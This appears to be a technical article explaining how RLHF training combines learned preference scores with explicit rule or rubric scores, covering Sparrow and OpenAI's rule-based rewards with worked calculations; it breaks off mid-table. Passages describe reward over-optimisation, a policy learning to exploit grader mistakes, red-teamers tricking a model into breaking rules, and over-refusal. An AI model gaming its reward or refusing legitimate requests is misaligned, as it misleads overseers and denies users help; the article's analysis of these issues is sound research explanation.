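# Hybrid rewards: combining explicit criteria with learned preference models when training language models

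## The two kinds of reward and the ways to combine them

A hybrid reward scores a language model's response during training by combining two judgements. One is an estimate of how much people would like the response, made by a model trained on human choices. The other is a check against written requirements, such as "does not judge the user" or "ends with the correct number". Developers use hybrid rewards in reinforcement learning, which comes after the language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The two judgements often disagree, and training needs a single number, so the developer has to choose how to combine them and how much weight to give each.

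### Training against a score

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a loop. The model writes a response, known as a rollout, to a prompt. A scoring procedure assigns the rollout a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this is simpler than reinforcement learning for robots or games, because a response does not determine the next prompt and the whole response usually gets one reward instead of one per step. A single number therefore has to reflect everything the developer wants from a response of several hundred words.

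*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes an early and influential example of training with a learned preference model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses and then ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, then trained the language model against it on 31,000 prompts. Because a reward model only approximates the judgements of the people who ranked the responses, training against it for too long can raise the reward while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty (the KL penalty) that grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from those it started with. Even with only one kind of reward, the size of the reward has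 to be balanced against the penalty, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the objective's optimum as halving the penalty's coefficient.

### What a preference reward model learns

A preference reward model takes a prompt and a response and puts out one score. Nobody supplies those scores as training data; labellers only choose between responses. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, links the choices to the scores:

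Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1.5 gives 82%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen response leads by 3, the loss is 0.05. If it trails by 3, the loss is 3.05.

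The formula uses only the difference between the scores. A reward model that gives two responses 4.0 and 2.5 has the same loss as one that gives them 104.0 and 102.5. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because labellers compare responses to the same prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as adding an arbitrary function of the prompt to the score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that reward functions that differ only in this way also have the same optimal policy under training with a KL penalty. A score of 0 is therefore not neutral, and a negative score need not mean a bad response. OpenAI set a zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that its contractors' demonstrations averaged 0, but a single shift for all prompts does not remove the arbitrary differences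 between prompts.

The scores therefore have no natural zero, and for a different reason they also have no natural unit of quality. A difference in Bradley-Terry scores is the log odds of a choice, which depends on how consistently people choose as well as on how good the responses are. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) separates the two by writing the score as a reward divided by a "temperature", which is higher when choices are more random. Multiplying both by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Two groups of labellers could hold the same view of two responses and still produce different score gaps because one group was less careful. Trained reward models do differ in scale, so *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides each model's scores by their standard deviation before comparing margins. A rule bonus of 2 points may therefore outweigh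 one reward model's scores but have little effect when added to another's.

Preference scores also leave the criteria implicit. In the InstructGPT project, labellers prioritised helpfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The reward model learns such a priority only through thousands of individual choices, so a developer who wants to change it needs new choices or some other correction. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and both their disagreements and their habits affect the score. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a systematic liking for familiar formats or concise answers can fit Bradley-Terry scores perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that the score reflects considered judgement.

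### Explicit scores from checkers and graders

An explicit score is based on a written requirement. A program can check some requirements by counting words, running a unit test or comparing a final answer with a reference. Others need judgement, so developers prompt a language model to grade the response. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for example, the grader answers "yes", "part" or "no" for each criterion, scored as 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively.

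A list of criteria for a prompt or a type of task is a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way of turning its verdicts into one score, a weighted sum:

s = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + w_K·s_K

A rubric for a medical question might have three criteria: "advises emergency care" (weight 3), "asks about current medicines" (weight 2) and "stays under 200 words" (weight 1). A response that meets the first and third criteria and gets half credit for the second earns 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points out of 6. Unlike with a preference score, a developer can see how each criterion contributed to the total, and can change a criterion by editing a line of text.

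Labellers judged responses against explicit criteria well before hybrid rewards became common. OpenAI's labellers recorded eleven yes-or-no attributes of InstructGPT outputs, including whether a response satisfied a constraint in the instruction and whether it gave harmful advice. OpenAI used these judgements to evaluate the models, and took the training reward from the preference reward model, with a KL penalty. A hybrid reward includes judgements of this kind in the training reward.

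Explicit criteria cover only what someone thought to write down, so a response can meet every line of a rubric and still be confusing, or wrong about something nobody listed. Rubrics are also coarse. *LexReward* (2026), a project on legal language models, reports that rubric rewards often give identical scores to responses of differing quality. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that quite different patterns of passed and failed criteria can add up to the same total.

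Even a simple requirement such as "the answer is correct" is hard to capture fully in a program. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested checking programs and a trained reward model for mathematics on 750 responses from three language models to 250 problems, chosen because their answers are hard to verify. The strictest checker accepted only 0.3% of the wrong answers, but it also recognised only 10.1% of the correct ones, since correct answers often came in a form it did not expect. The best checker recognised 68.4% and accepted no wrong answers. The reward model, set to a lenient threshold, recognised 91.7% of the correct answers but accepted 46.4% of the wrong ones. Given the choice of problems, these figures exaggerate how badly checkers do on ordinary mathematics. Still, the checkers mainly erred by rejecting correct answers and the reward model by accepting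 wrong ones, which is the best reason to expect that combining them would help.

### From a reward to an update

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an additional network to predict the reward and uses the gap between actual and predicted reward to estimate each rollout's advantage. It makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely, and clips the update to limit how far one batch can move the model.

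Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no predicting network. For each prompt it samples a group of rollouts, scores all of them and compares each with the rest of the group. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the formula:

advantage of rollout i = (R(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean cancels any constant that the reward model adds to all scores for one prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards in the group spread, cancels the unit of the total reward but not the relative size of two parts within it. If every rollout in the group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning. Tao and colleagues list this among the main drawbacks of pass-or-fail checks. Adding a preference score can break such ties.

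Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much different prompts count. If seven of eight rollouts pass a check, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each pass gets +0.38. If four pass and four fail, the advantages are +1 and −1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the size of the update for large groups. With a pass rate of p, it is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) with the division and to p(1 − p) without it, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm. A prompt with a pass rate of seven in eight therefore gets an update 66% as large as an evenly split prompt does with the division, and 44% as large without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) is right that the division makes nearly unanimous groups "louder", but it goes too far in describing evenly split ones as almost inaudible, since they still get larger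 updates.

With a hybrid reward, once all rollouts for a prompt satisfy the rule, only the preference scores distinguish them. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards then magnifies small differences in those scores, even if they are noise. For example, rewards of 2.50, 2.51 and 2.52 produce advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

### Four forms of combination

Let r be the preference score, s the explicit score and R the reward that training uses. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

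R = r + w·s

The weight w sets how many points of preference score the rule is worth, though its actual influence also depends on how widely each part varies. Because the parts are added, a response can make up for breaking the rule with a high enough preference score. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two preference reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. One response beats a reference response with a probability of 90% on both properties. Another does so with a probability of 45% on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total, although the second response would lose to the reference more often than not on helpfulness.

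Compensation can also be harmful within a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on clinical consultations with a rubric that added up the scores on its criteria. The model's responses covered more of the rubric, but their appropriateness, judged on separate criteria from physicians, fell below its level before this training. One response advised calling 911 only after 2,165 characters. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Adding up the scores was therefore part of the problem, but the other two thirds of the loss had some other cause or needed a stronger remedy.

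A multiplier removes the option of compensating for a complete failure:

R = s × r

Multiplying the preference score r by a pass-or-fail rule score s works as a gate, because a response that breaks the rule gets 0 whatever its preference score. A milder gate caps the reward of a response that fails, so that R = min(r, cap) whenever s = 0. Multiplication also works with graded scores, so a grader's score of 0.5 halves the preference score.

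A constraint treats the rule as a condition on the model's behaviour as a whole:

maximise the average of r, subject to: average of s ≥ d

Here d is the compliance level the developer requires, for instance 0.95 if 95% of responses must follow the rule. A common way to solve such a problem is to train on r + λ·s and adjust λ during training, raising it while compliance is below d and lowering it while compliance is above, so the developer doesn't have to choose λ by hand.

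In the form known as conditioning, the criteria become part of the reward model's input:

R = r(x, c, y)

where x is the prompt, c the text of the criteria and y the response. Shan and Shao use similar notation for graders that score one criterion at a time. In a rubric-conditioned reward model, a single trained model reads the criteria and produces the reward. The formula contains no balancing weight, because the balance lies inside the trained model.

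### One example, worked through

Suppose a model writes three responses to one prompt. A is the most attractive but breaks a rule. B and C both keep it.

| Response | Preference score | Rule score | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 2 | Sum, w = 4 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| B | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

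With a weight of 1, A wins despite breaking the rule. With a weight of 2, B wins but A still beats C. With a weight of 4, B and C, which both follow the rule, beat A. Each overtakes A once the weight exceeds the gap between its preference score and A's, which is 1.5 for B and 3 for C. The gaps may be larger on another prompt, so no fixed weight guarantees that responses that follow the rule always win unless the preference scores have a limited range.

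A weight that ranks the right response first can still reinforce a response that breaks the rule. If GRPO trains on these three responses with a weight of 2, the advantages are +0.27 for A, +1.07 for B and −1.34 for C, so training makes the rule-breaking A more likely and the rule-keeping C less likely, even though B ranks first. With a weight of 4, the advantages of A and C are −1.14 and −0.16, and only B becomes more likely.

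A very large weight enforces the rule on this prompt, but the model learns very little about quality for as long as some of its rollouts break the rule. With a weight of 100, B and C get advantages of +0.72 and +0.69, so the update barely favors B over C.

The multiplier gives 0, 2.5 and 1.0. Each is 4 less than the corresponding sum with a weight of 4, and since GRPO subtracts the group mean, the two methods produce identical advantages here. This agreement depends on the preference scores being positive. Subtracting 5 from all three scores changes them to −1.0, −2.5 and −4.0 without changing the Bradley-Terry loss. The weighted sum still ranks the responses in the same order, but the multiplier now gives A 0, B −2.5 and C −4.0, so A ranks first even though it breaks the rule.

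A multiplier therefore needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone do not provide. Wang and colleagues face the same problem with non-linear transformations of the score, and they solve it by comparing each response with a reference response to the same prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they estimated the 85th percentile score from 64 sampled responses per prompt. If r_ref is the reference score, σ(r − r_ref) lies between 0 and 1 and does not change when all the scores for a prompt shift by the same amount. With a reference score of 2.0, A, B and C come to 0.88, 0.62 and 0.27. Multiplying by the rule score gives 0, 0.62 and 0.27, regardless of any constant the reward model adds.

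The same researchers combine helpfulness and harmlessness by adding the logarithms of these quantities. This favours responses that are good on both counts, if the two judgements are independent for a given response. In their experiments, it outperformed adding the raw scores at every KL penalty strength they tried, as measured by a separate evaluator model. Both rewards came from preference models, so the result is at most suggestive for hybrid rewards.

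A constraint applies to how often the model keeps the rule across its responses, so it can't be checked on A alone. If the model wrote A, B and C equally often, it would keep the rule two thirds of the time, which meets a target of 60% but not one of 95%. With the 95% target, λ rises, and once it passes 3, B and C both score higher than A. Even then, the model may still write some responses like A, since the target allows one violation in twenty.

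With conditioning, there is no turning point to calculate. A reward model given the rule might score A at 1.0 instead of 4.0, or it might still rank A first. The result depends on whether its training comparisons included enough cases in which an attractive response lost because it broke a stated rule.

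## Sparrow: a preference model plus a rule model

In September 2022 DeepMind presented Sparrow, a dialogue agent that answered questions and could search Google for supporting evidence. DeepMind trained it on the sum of two learned scores, one for how much people liked a response and one for whether the response broke a rule. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022) describes the method. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) calls Sparrow a research model and proof of concept, and VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* reports that Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said it was not ready for deployment. The evidence about Sparrow therefore comes from conversations with study participants, not public use.

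### Two models, two kinds of conversation

To train the preference reward model, DeepMind showed participants several answers to the same question and asked which they liked most. Some answers included evidence from the internet and some didn't, so the model also learned when an answer should have evidence.

To build the second model, DeepMind first wrote a list of rules for the agent, such as "don't make threatening statements" and rules against giving possibly harmful advice or claiming to be a person. Participants then tried to trick the agent into breaking these rules, and DeepMind used their judgements to train a rule model. This model takes a conversation and the text of one rule, and estimates the probability that the agent broke that rule. According to *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), Sparrow used more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations.

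Like the conditioned reward models of the previous section, the rule model reads the rule as input, but its output covers only that rule. DeepMind still had to decide outside the model how much the rule should count against being helpful. Unlike a checker or a prompted grader, the rule model is trained to estimate human judgement. So is the preference model, and both are therefore open to over-optimisation. Mu and colleagues add that turning written rules into training data for a reward model can lose part of what the rules specify. As partial protection, DeepMind kept collecting conversations with Sparrow and adding them to the training data, so that the reward models could learn from its newer failures.

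### The training reward

Preference scores have no natural unit, so simply adding them to the rule model's probabilities would let their accidental spread decide the balance. Sparrow's reward therefore normalises the scores first, and has this structure:

R = r′ + (s′₁ + s′₂ + … + s′ₙ) / n − length penalty − penalty for an invalid response

Here r′ is the normalised preference score and s′ᵢ is the normalised score for rule i, which is higher when the rule model predicts that the agent followed the rule. Glaese and colleagues describe normalising each reward model in their main text, and the formula in their appendix whitens each rule score separately by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The formula then adds the average of the n rule scores to the preference score. Simple programs compute the two penalties, one for long responses and the other for responses in the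 wrong format.

Normalising looks like a neutral step that puts everything on one scale. In fact it sets the price of breaking a rule, and it sets it by how rare violations are. Suppose a rule model is always certain and always right, so that it gives 1 when the agent keeps a rule and 0 when the agent breaks it. If the agent breaks the rule in 5% of its responses, the standard deviation of these scores is 0.22, and after whitening the gap between keeping and breaking the rule is 1 / 0.22, or about 4.6. With 20 rules in the average, the total reward falls by 4.6 / 20 = 0.23. The same calculation for other frequencies gives the following hypothetical prices, in units of one standard deviation of the preference score:

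| Share of responses that break the rule | Gap after whitening | Cost of breaking it, 20 rules | Cost of breaking it, 40 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 1.58 | 0.79 |

The penalty is small for breaking a rule that the agent breaks constantly and large for breaking one that it hardly ever breaks, regardless of how serious the violation is. A threat is penalized more than careless medical advice only if threats are rarer in the responses from which the developer computed the standard deviation. Adding rules also reduces the penalty for breaking each existing one, so going from 20 rules to 40 halves it. These penalties are defensible as a default, and a real rule model gives intermediate probabilities that make them less extreme, but a developer setting them directly would be very unlikely to choose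 these values.

Normalising the preference scores can also cause a problem, because a reward model can add an arbitrary constant to every score for a given prompt. These constants inflate the standard deviation if a developer computes it over many conversations. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 between conversations and, independently, 1 between responses within a conversation, the overall standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. A 1-point lead over a rival response then shrinks to 0.45 after normalisation, which gives the rules more influence even though the developer did not choose to weight them more heavily.

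### A different formula for choosing answers

DeepMind also used the same two models after training, to rerank responses. The agent wrote several candidate responses, and the user saw the one with the highest score. This score is calculated by multiplying two factors, whereas the training reward is calculated by addition. The first factor is the estimated probability that people would prefer the response to an average one, and the second falls as rule violations become more likely.

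For example, with a single rule and two candidates, the first might have a 90% chance of beating an average response but only a 20% chance of keeping the rule, which gives a score of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the second has chances of 45% and 98%, it scores 0.44, so the user sees the second. When the rule model is certain of a violation, the score is zero, however strongly the preference model favors the response. Comparing candidates with an average response gives the preference score a meaningful zero, as reference responses later did for Wang and colleagues.

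Sparrow's designers thus used a sum for training and a product for selection, and the two can rank the same pair of responses differently. When they do, training makes the rule-breaking response more likely and reranking then rejects it. Reranking is a sensible second safeguard, but it only works if at least one candidate is acceptable. It also makes the training reward hard to judge from the finished system, because it can filter out bad responses that the reward encouraged.

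### Did the combination beat its parts?

Participants who tried to trick the finished system into breaking its rules succeeded in 8% of cases, and DeepMind reports that its original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. When Sparrow was asked factual questions, participants judged that it gave a plausible answer supported by evidence 78% of the time, a large improvement on the baselines. Sparrow therefore got better at following rules without becoming useless. But it differed from the original model in its training data, use of evidence, reinforcement learning and reranking, so the 8% reflects the combined effect of these changes.

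Isolating the effect of the reward would require three otherwise identical agents: one trained on the preference score, one on the rule scores and one on both. The closest comparison Glaese and colleagues offer is an ablation, in which they change parts of the training and plot how often people prefer each agent's responses and how often each agent breaks a rule under adversarial questioning. It falls short of the ideal comparison in two ways.

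The Sparrow agent presented as combining the preference and rule models was trained with the joint reward and also with red-team data, meaning conversations designed to provoke violations. As expected, it broke fewer rules. But the red-team data could have lowered the violation rate even without a rule model, because it gives the agent more practice at handling provocations. It is also possible that the rule model and the red-team data only work well together, since an agent that never meets a provocation has little to learn from a rule model. Separating these explanations would require comparing agents trained on the same data with different rewards.

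The account of the ablation also doesn't mention an agent trained on the rule scores alone. It is reasonable to guess that such an agent would often refuse requests, since refusals would rarely threaten, insult or mislead anyone, and this is probably the best argument for including the preference score in the reward. How often it would refuse depends on the rules, the length penalty and the model it started from. Without measuring such an agent, nobody can say how much the preference score improved helpfulness or how many violations it added.

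Sparrow's results therefore don't show whether a joint reward does at least as well as either of its parts on both preference and violation rates, or merely trades one for the other. The evaluation would also have made a trade hard to notice, because the preference rates come from ordinary conversations and the violation rates from hostile ones. An agent that became far too cautious with sensitive but legitimate questions would break fewer rules in the hostile conversations, and it might lose little in preference rate if few ordinary conversations touched on such questions.

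### What nobody checked

The formula also did not guarantee that its total ranked responses correctly. Suppose a user asks how to hotwire a car, a request that Sparrow declines in one of DeepMind's published examples. One candidate response gives instructions, another politely refuses, and the instructions lead by 0.8 on the normalised preference score. If 5% of responses break the rule against illegal advice, the penalty from the table above is 0.23, and the instructions score 0.57 higher overall. If only 0.1% do, the penalty is 1.58, and the refusal scores 0.78 higher. The ranking reverses even though the responses and people's opinions of them are the same. If the refusal is shorter, it also receives a smaller length penalty, which shifts the result again.

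In this example both models are right. People who want to hotwire a car may well prefer instructions, and the rule model correctly detects the violation. Testing each model on its own data, however thoroughly, would not reveal that their sum rewards the wrong response. A developer can detect this problem by collecting a few responses to the same prompt, deciding which should rank highest under the rules, computing the total reward for each and counting how often the order is wrong. This test requires few resources compared with reinforcement learning.

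Two years later, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI cited this as a difference between Sparrow and their own method, which fits the weights of the rule scores so that the total reward ranks responses correctly.

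## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: weights fitted so that the sum ranks correctly

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI add a rule score to a preference score, as DeepMind did for Sparrow, but set the weights differently. They generate responses whose correct order they already know, then fit the weights until the total reward reproduces that order. They call the fitted part a rule-based reward. According to their paper, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has used such rewards in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4. The published experiments use a simplified policy covering only four kinds of harm, so they are evidence about the method, not about any released model.

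OpenAI developed the method because of problems with human safety labels. In one experiment, annotators who ranked responses to self-harm requests favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Removing such a bias from preference data usually means relabelling the data or collecting more, whereas a developer can edit a written rule directly.

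### The two parts of the reward

The preference reward model in these experiments learned nothing about safety, because annotators compared responses only by helpfulness and none of the conversations contained a request for unsafe content. Its scores on requests that a chatbot should refuse did not separate perfect refusals from clumsy ones, or even from responses that supplied the disallowed content, so the rules have to provide that entire ordering.

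The rules come from a policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, which assigns each request one of three types of response. In a hard refusal, the model briefly apologizes and says it can't help. A soft refusal, for users who talk about harming themselves, also acknowledges how the user feels. The third type, compliance, is for ordinary requests and for those that discuss harmful material without asking for more of it, such as a request to classify a hateful comment. Mu and colleagues include these borderline cases to prevent over-refusal, where the model refuses requests it should answer.

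They then break the policy into 21 propositions, each a yes-or-no statement about a response, such as "Response contains a short apology" or "Uses language that is insulting". They found that language models are more accurate at judging single statements like these than at rating a response against a whole policy. For each proposition, they prompt a grader model and calculate the probability that the statement is true from how likely the model is to answer "yes" or "no".

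The reward also uses the probabilities of five classes: ideal, acceptable but with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. The researchers calculate these by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions relevant to each class and rescaling the results across the classes. The classes let the sum account for combinations of propositions. Without them, an apology would earn the same number of points whether or not a refusal followed, whereas the "ideal" class for hard refusals requires both.

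If φᵢ is the grader's probability for one proposition or class, the total reward is:

R = r + w₁·φ₁ + w₂·φ₂ + … + w_N·φ_N

Here r is the preference score, and N is 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests the model should answer. The same proposition can count for or against a response, depending on the request. For example, a hard refusal must say that the model can't help, but saying so in response to a harmless question is a fault.

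The researchers labelled only 518 responses and used them to adjust the grader's prompts. With the largest grader, accuracy averaged 93.6% across the propositions and was lowest, at 82.9%, for whether a response fully and accurately answers the request. This is also the quality that the preference score is best suited to measure, which is a good reason to keep that score in the sum.

### Fitting the weights

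To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues used about 6,700 prompts with four synthetic responses each. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, the four might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one response with the disallowed content. The researchers prompted a helpful-only language model to write each kind, used automated graders to check that each response had the intended traits, and sampled again when one didn't. Nobody had to compare the responses by hand, because the rules specify which traits are better.

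For each pair in which one response should rank above the other, the weights are adjusted to minimise a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

The loss is zero once the better response outscores the worse one by at least 1. The fit averages this loss over all the pairs.

Suppose the reward model scores an ideal refusal at −1 and a disallowed answer at 2, and one feature is 1 for the refusal and 0 for the answer. If the feature's weight is 0, the loss is 1 + 2 − (−1) = 4. A weight of 3 raises the refusal's total to 2, which ties the two responses and leaves a loss of 1. A weight of 4 raises the refusal's total to 3, which gives it the required margin of 1 and reduces the loss to zero.

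A third response makes the problem harder. Suppose a judgmental refusal has a preference score of −0.5 and should rank between the other two. There are now two features, one for refusing and one for being judgmental:

| Response | Preference score | Refuses | Judgmental | Total, weights 4 and 0 | Total, weights 4 and −1.5 | Total, weights 5 and −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | −1.0 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
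| Judgmental refusal | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Disallowed answer | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The refusal weight of 4, which was enough to rank two responses correctly, now puts the judgmental refusal first. Penalising the judgmental tone by 1.5 corrects this, but it also ties that refusal with the disallowed answer. Raising the refusal weight to 5 gives every pair the required margin. Fitting weights by hand for about 20 features and thousands of prompts would be impractical, but a laptop can do it in a couple of minutes.

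The procedure deals with two of the difficulties of preference scores described earlier. The loss uses only differences, so a constant that the reward model adds to every score for one prompt cancels. The weights also adapt to the reward model's unit. If the scores in the first example were doubled to −2 and 4, the fit would need a weight of 7 instead of 4. Fitting the weights also compensates for a grader that gives less extreme values. If the feature were 0.9 for the ideal refusal and 0.1 for the disallowed answer, the necessary weight would rise from 4 to 5. But the margin stays at 1 whatever the unit, so it is large when a reward model's scores lie close together and negligible when they spread over hundreds of points.

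Every prompt of a given response type shares one set of weights. Suppose three prompts need weights of 2, 4 and 9 on the same feature to bring their hinge loss to zero. If the fit minimised only the hinge loss, the weight would rise to 9 for all three because of the hardest prompt. Mu and colleagues limit this with weight decay, a pull towards zero that grows with the weight. With the usual form of weight decay and their chosen strength of 0.05, the weight in this example would stop at about 6.7. That is too low for the third prompt, where the wrong response leads by 8. A strength of 0.04 would let the weight reach 8.3, enough to rank the responses to all three prompts correctly. Mu and colleagues picked the largest strength that did not increase ranking errors on their test data, so on these three prompts they would have rejected 0.05.

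OpenAI says it aims to enforce the safety preferences without changing the total reward more than needed, so that the preference reward model can still guide things like writing style. This is a sensible way to choose a balancing weight, and clearer than normalising the scores and accepting whatever balance results. But the fit only finds weights that rank known responses correctly, and doesn't account for how many over-refusals a developer would accept to prevent one dangerous answer.

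### Checking the reward before training

Before reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues ran the ranking test that Sparrow lacked. They kept some of the prompts out of the fit and counted how often the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one. They express this as a share of all comparisons that involve an ideal response. The error rate depended heavily on the size of the grader:

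| Grader | Hard refusals | Soft refusals | Requests to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Medium | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Small | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Extra small | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |

With small graders, most of the errors are on requests that the model should answer. If these errors matter in training, a small grader should produce a model that refuses too much. Over-refusals did fall as the grader grew, while safety stayed about constant. This is the best evidence that the check is useful, because a quick calculation on prepared responses pointed to the trained model's main fault.

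The check also shows that the fit needs only about 300 prompts per category, or 1,200 responses, to reach a low error rate. OpenAI's InstructGPT reward model needed rankings for 33,000 prompts, but it had to learn what people like from text, whereas this fit only sets about 20 numbers. The 300 prompts are enough only if a preference reward model and a working grader already exist.

A low error rate can hide mistakes because the metric ignores the order of two flawed responses. With weights of 3.5 and −1.5 in the table of three responses above, the disallowed answer would score 2 and the judgmental refusal 1.5, yet the error rate would be zero because the ideal refusal would still come first with 2.5. The error rate is also probably lower on the test data than it would be in real use. Automated graders, including those used in the reward, had already filtered the synthetic responses, so the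 test data probably contain fewer responses that they misjudge.

The model being trained will also write responses outside the set used to fit the weights. With the weight of 4, a disallowed answer with a preference score of 3.5 would score higher than the ideal refusal, which totals 3. The reward in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) prevents this by giving clearly unsafe content zero, however helpful it is.

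The ranking also depends on whether each prompt is correctly labelled as one to refuse or one to answer. Mu and colleagues labelled the prompts automatically. Human labels disagreed on 15% of the prompts the system marked as requests to answer, and on 10% of those it marked for hard refusal. Some of these will be borderline cases on which people would also disagree. Where the automatic label is simply wrong, the reward trains the wrong behaviour, however well its weights are fitted.

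### Large models: a clear gain over one baseline

The main experiment compares three language models trained with PPO. The first used the helpful-only preference score alone. The second used a preference reward model whose training data also included human safety ratings. Annotators who knew the policy gave these ratings, scoring four responses per prompt from 1 to 7. The third used the hybrid reward. All three models were about the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI trained them on a much reduced mix of data.

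Researchers on the team then judged responses without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the percentage of responses free of disallowed content, the percentage of safe requests that the model did not refuse, and the F1 score, which combines the two percentages a and b as 2ab / (a + b). The figures after ± are standard errors, which estimate how much a result might vary by chance.

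| Training reward | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only preference score | 93.6 ± 1.3 | 98.1 ± 0.8 | 95.8 ± 0.8 |
| Preference score with human safety data | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 84.7 ± 2.2 | 91.7 ± 1.3 |
| Hybrid | 97.3 ± 0.9 | 97.0 ± 1.0 | 97.1 ± 0.7 |

The hybrid's lead of 5.4 points over the model with human safety data is more than three times its standard error, if the errors are independent. A sample from the paper shows why the hybrid leads. When asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the model with human safety data apologised and declined, while the other two explained how to do it.

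The hybrid's lead over the helpful-only model is 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.1. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance roughly one time in five, so the F1 scores are not enough to establish that the hybrid beat the preference score alone.

They may also hide a real difference in safety. The evaluators classed 283 of the prompts as requests to answer and 70 as calling for a hard refusal. A result of 93.6% on 70 responses would have a standard error of 2.9 points. The reported standard error of 1.3 fits about 330 responses, so the safety column probably includes the safe requests, where responses rarely contain anything disallowed. Out of 330, the reported percentages correspond to 21 unsafe responses from the helpful-only model and 9 from the hybrid, and most of that difference comes from a small part of the test.

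F1 also gives equal weight to safety and to avoiding over-refusal. A developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the model trained on human safety data, because the evaluators found no disallowed content in its responses.

General ability changed little. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the hybrid model scored 74.4%, against 75.9% for the helpful-only model and 75.6% for the model trained on human safety data, with standard errors of just under one percentage point. Results on three other ability tests were also close.

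### An evaluation that reuses the training rules

Mu and colleagues also ran an internal automated evaluation on 1,338 prompts. The hybrid scored an F1 of 94.4, compared with 92.1 for the helpful-only model and 91.1 for the model with human safety data. The researchers themselves raise the objection that the evaluation uses the same propositions as the training reward. A model could therefore learn to exploit the grader's mistakes and score higher without behaving better.

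The researchers reply in part that the evaluation differs from the reward, because it uses new prompts and turns the grader's probabilities into yes-or-no labels instead of applying the fitted weights. But a grader that misclassifies evasive answers as helpful would also do so on new prompts. The researchers also cite the grader's high accuracy on their 518 labelled responses. This is only mildly reassuring, because the labelled set predates the training, and reinforcement learning can move a model towards responses that the grader misjudges.

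The outside evaluations provide much stronger evidence. For unsafe requests, the team sampled five responses to each of 790 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Three automated judges then estimated the share of safe responses. One used the training propositions, one was OpenAI's moderation model, and one was Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta.

| Training reward | Training propositions | OpenAI's moderation model | Llama Guard 2 |
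|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only preference score | 69.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| Preference score with human safety data | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
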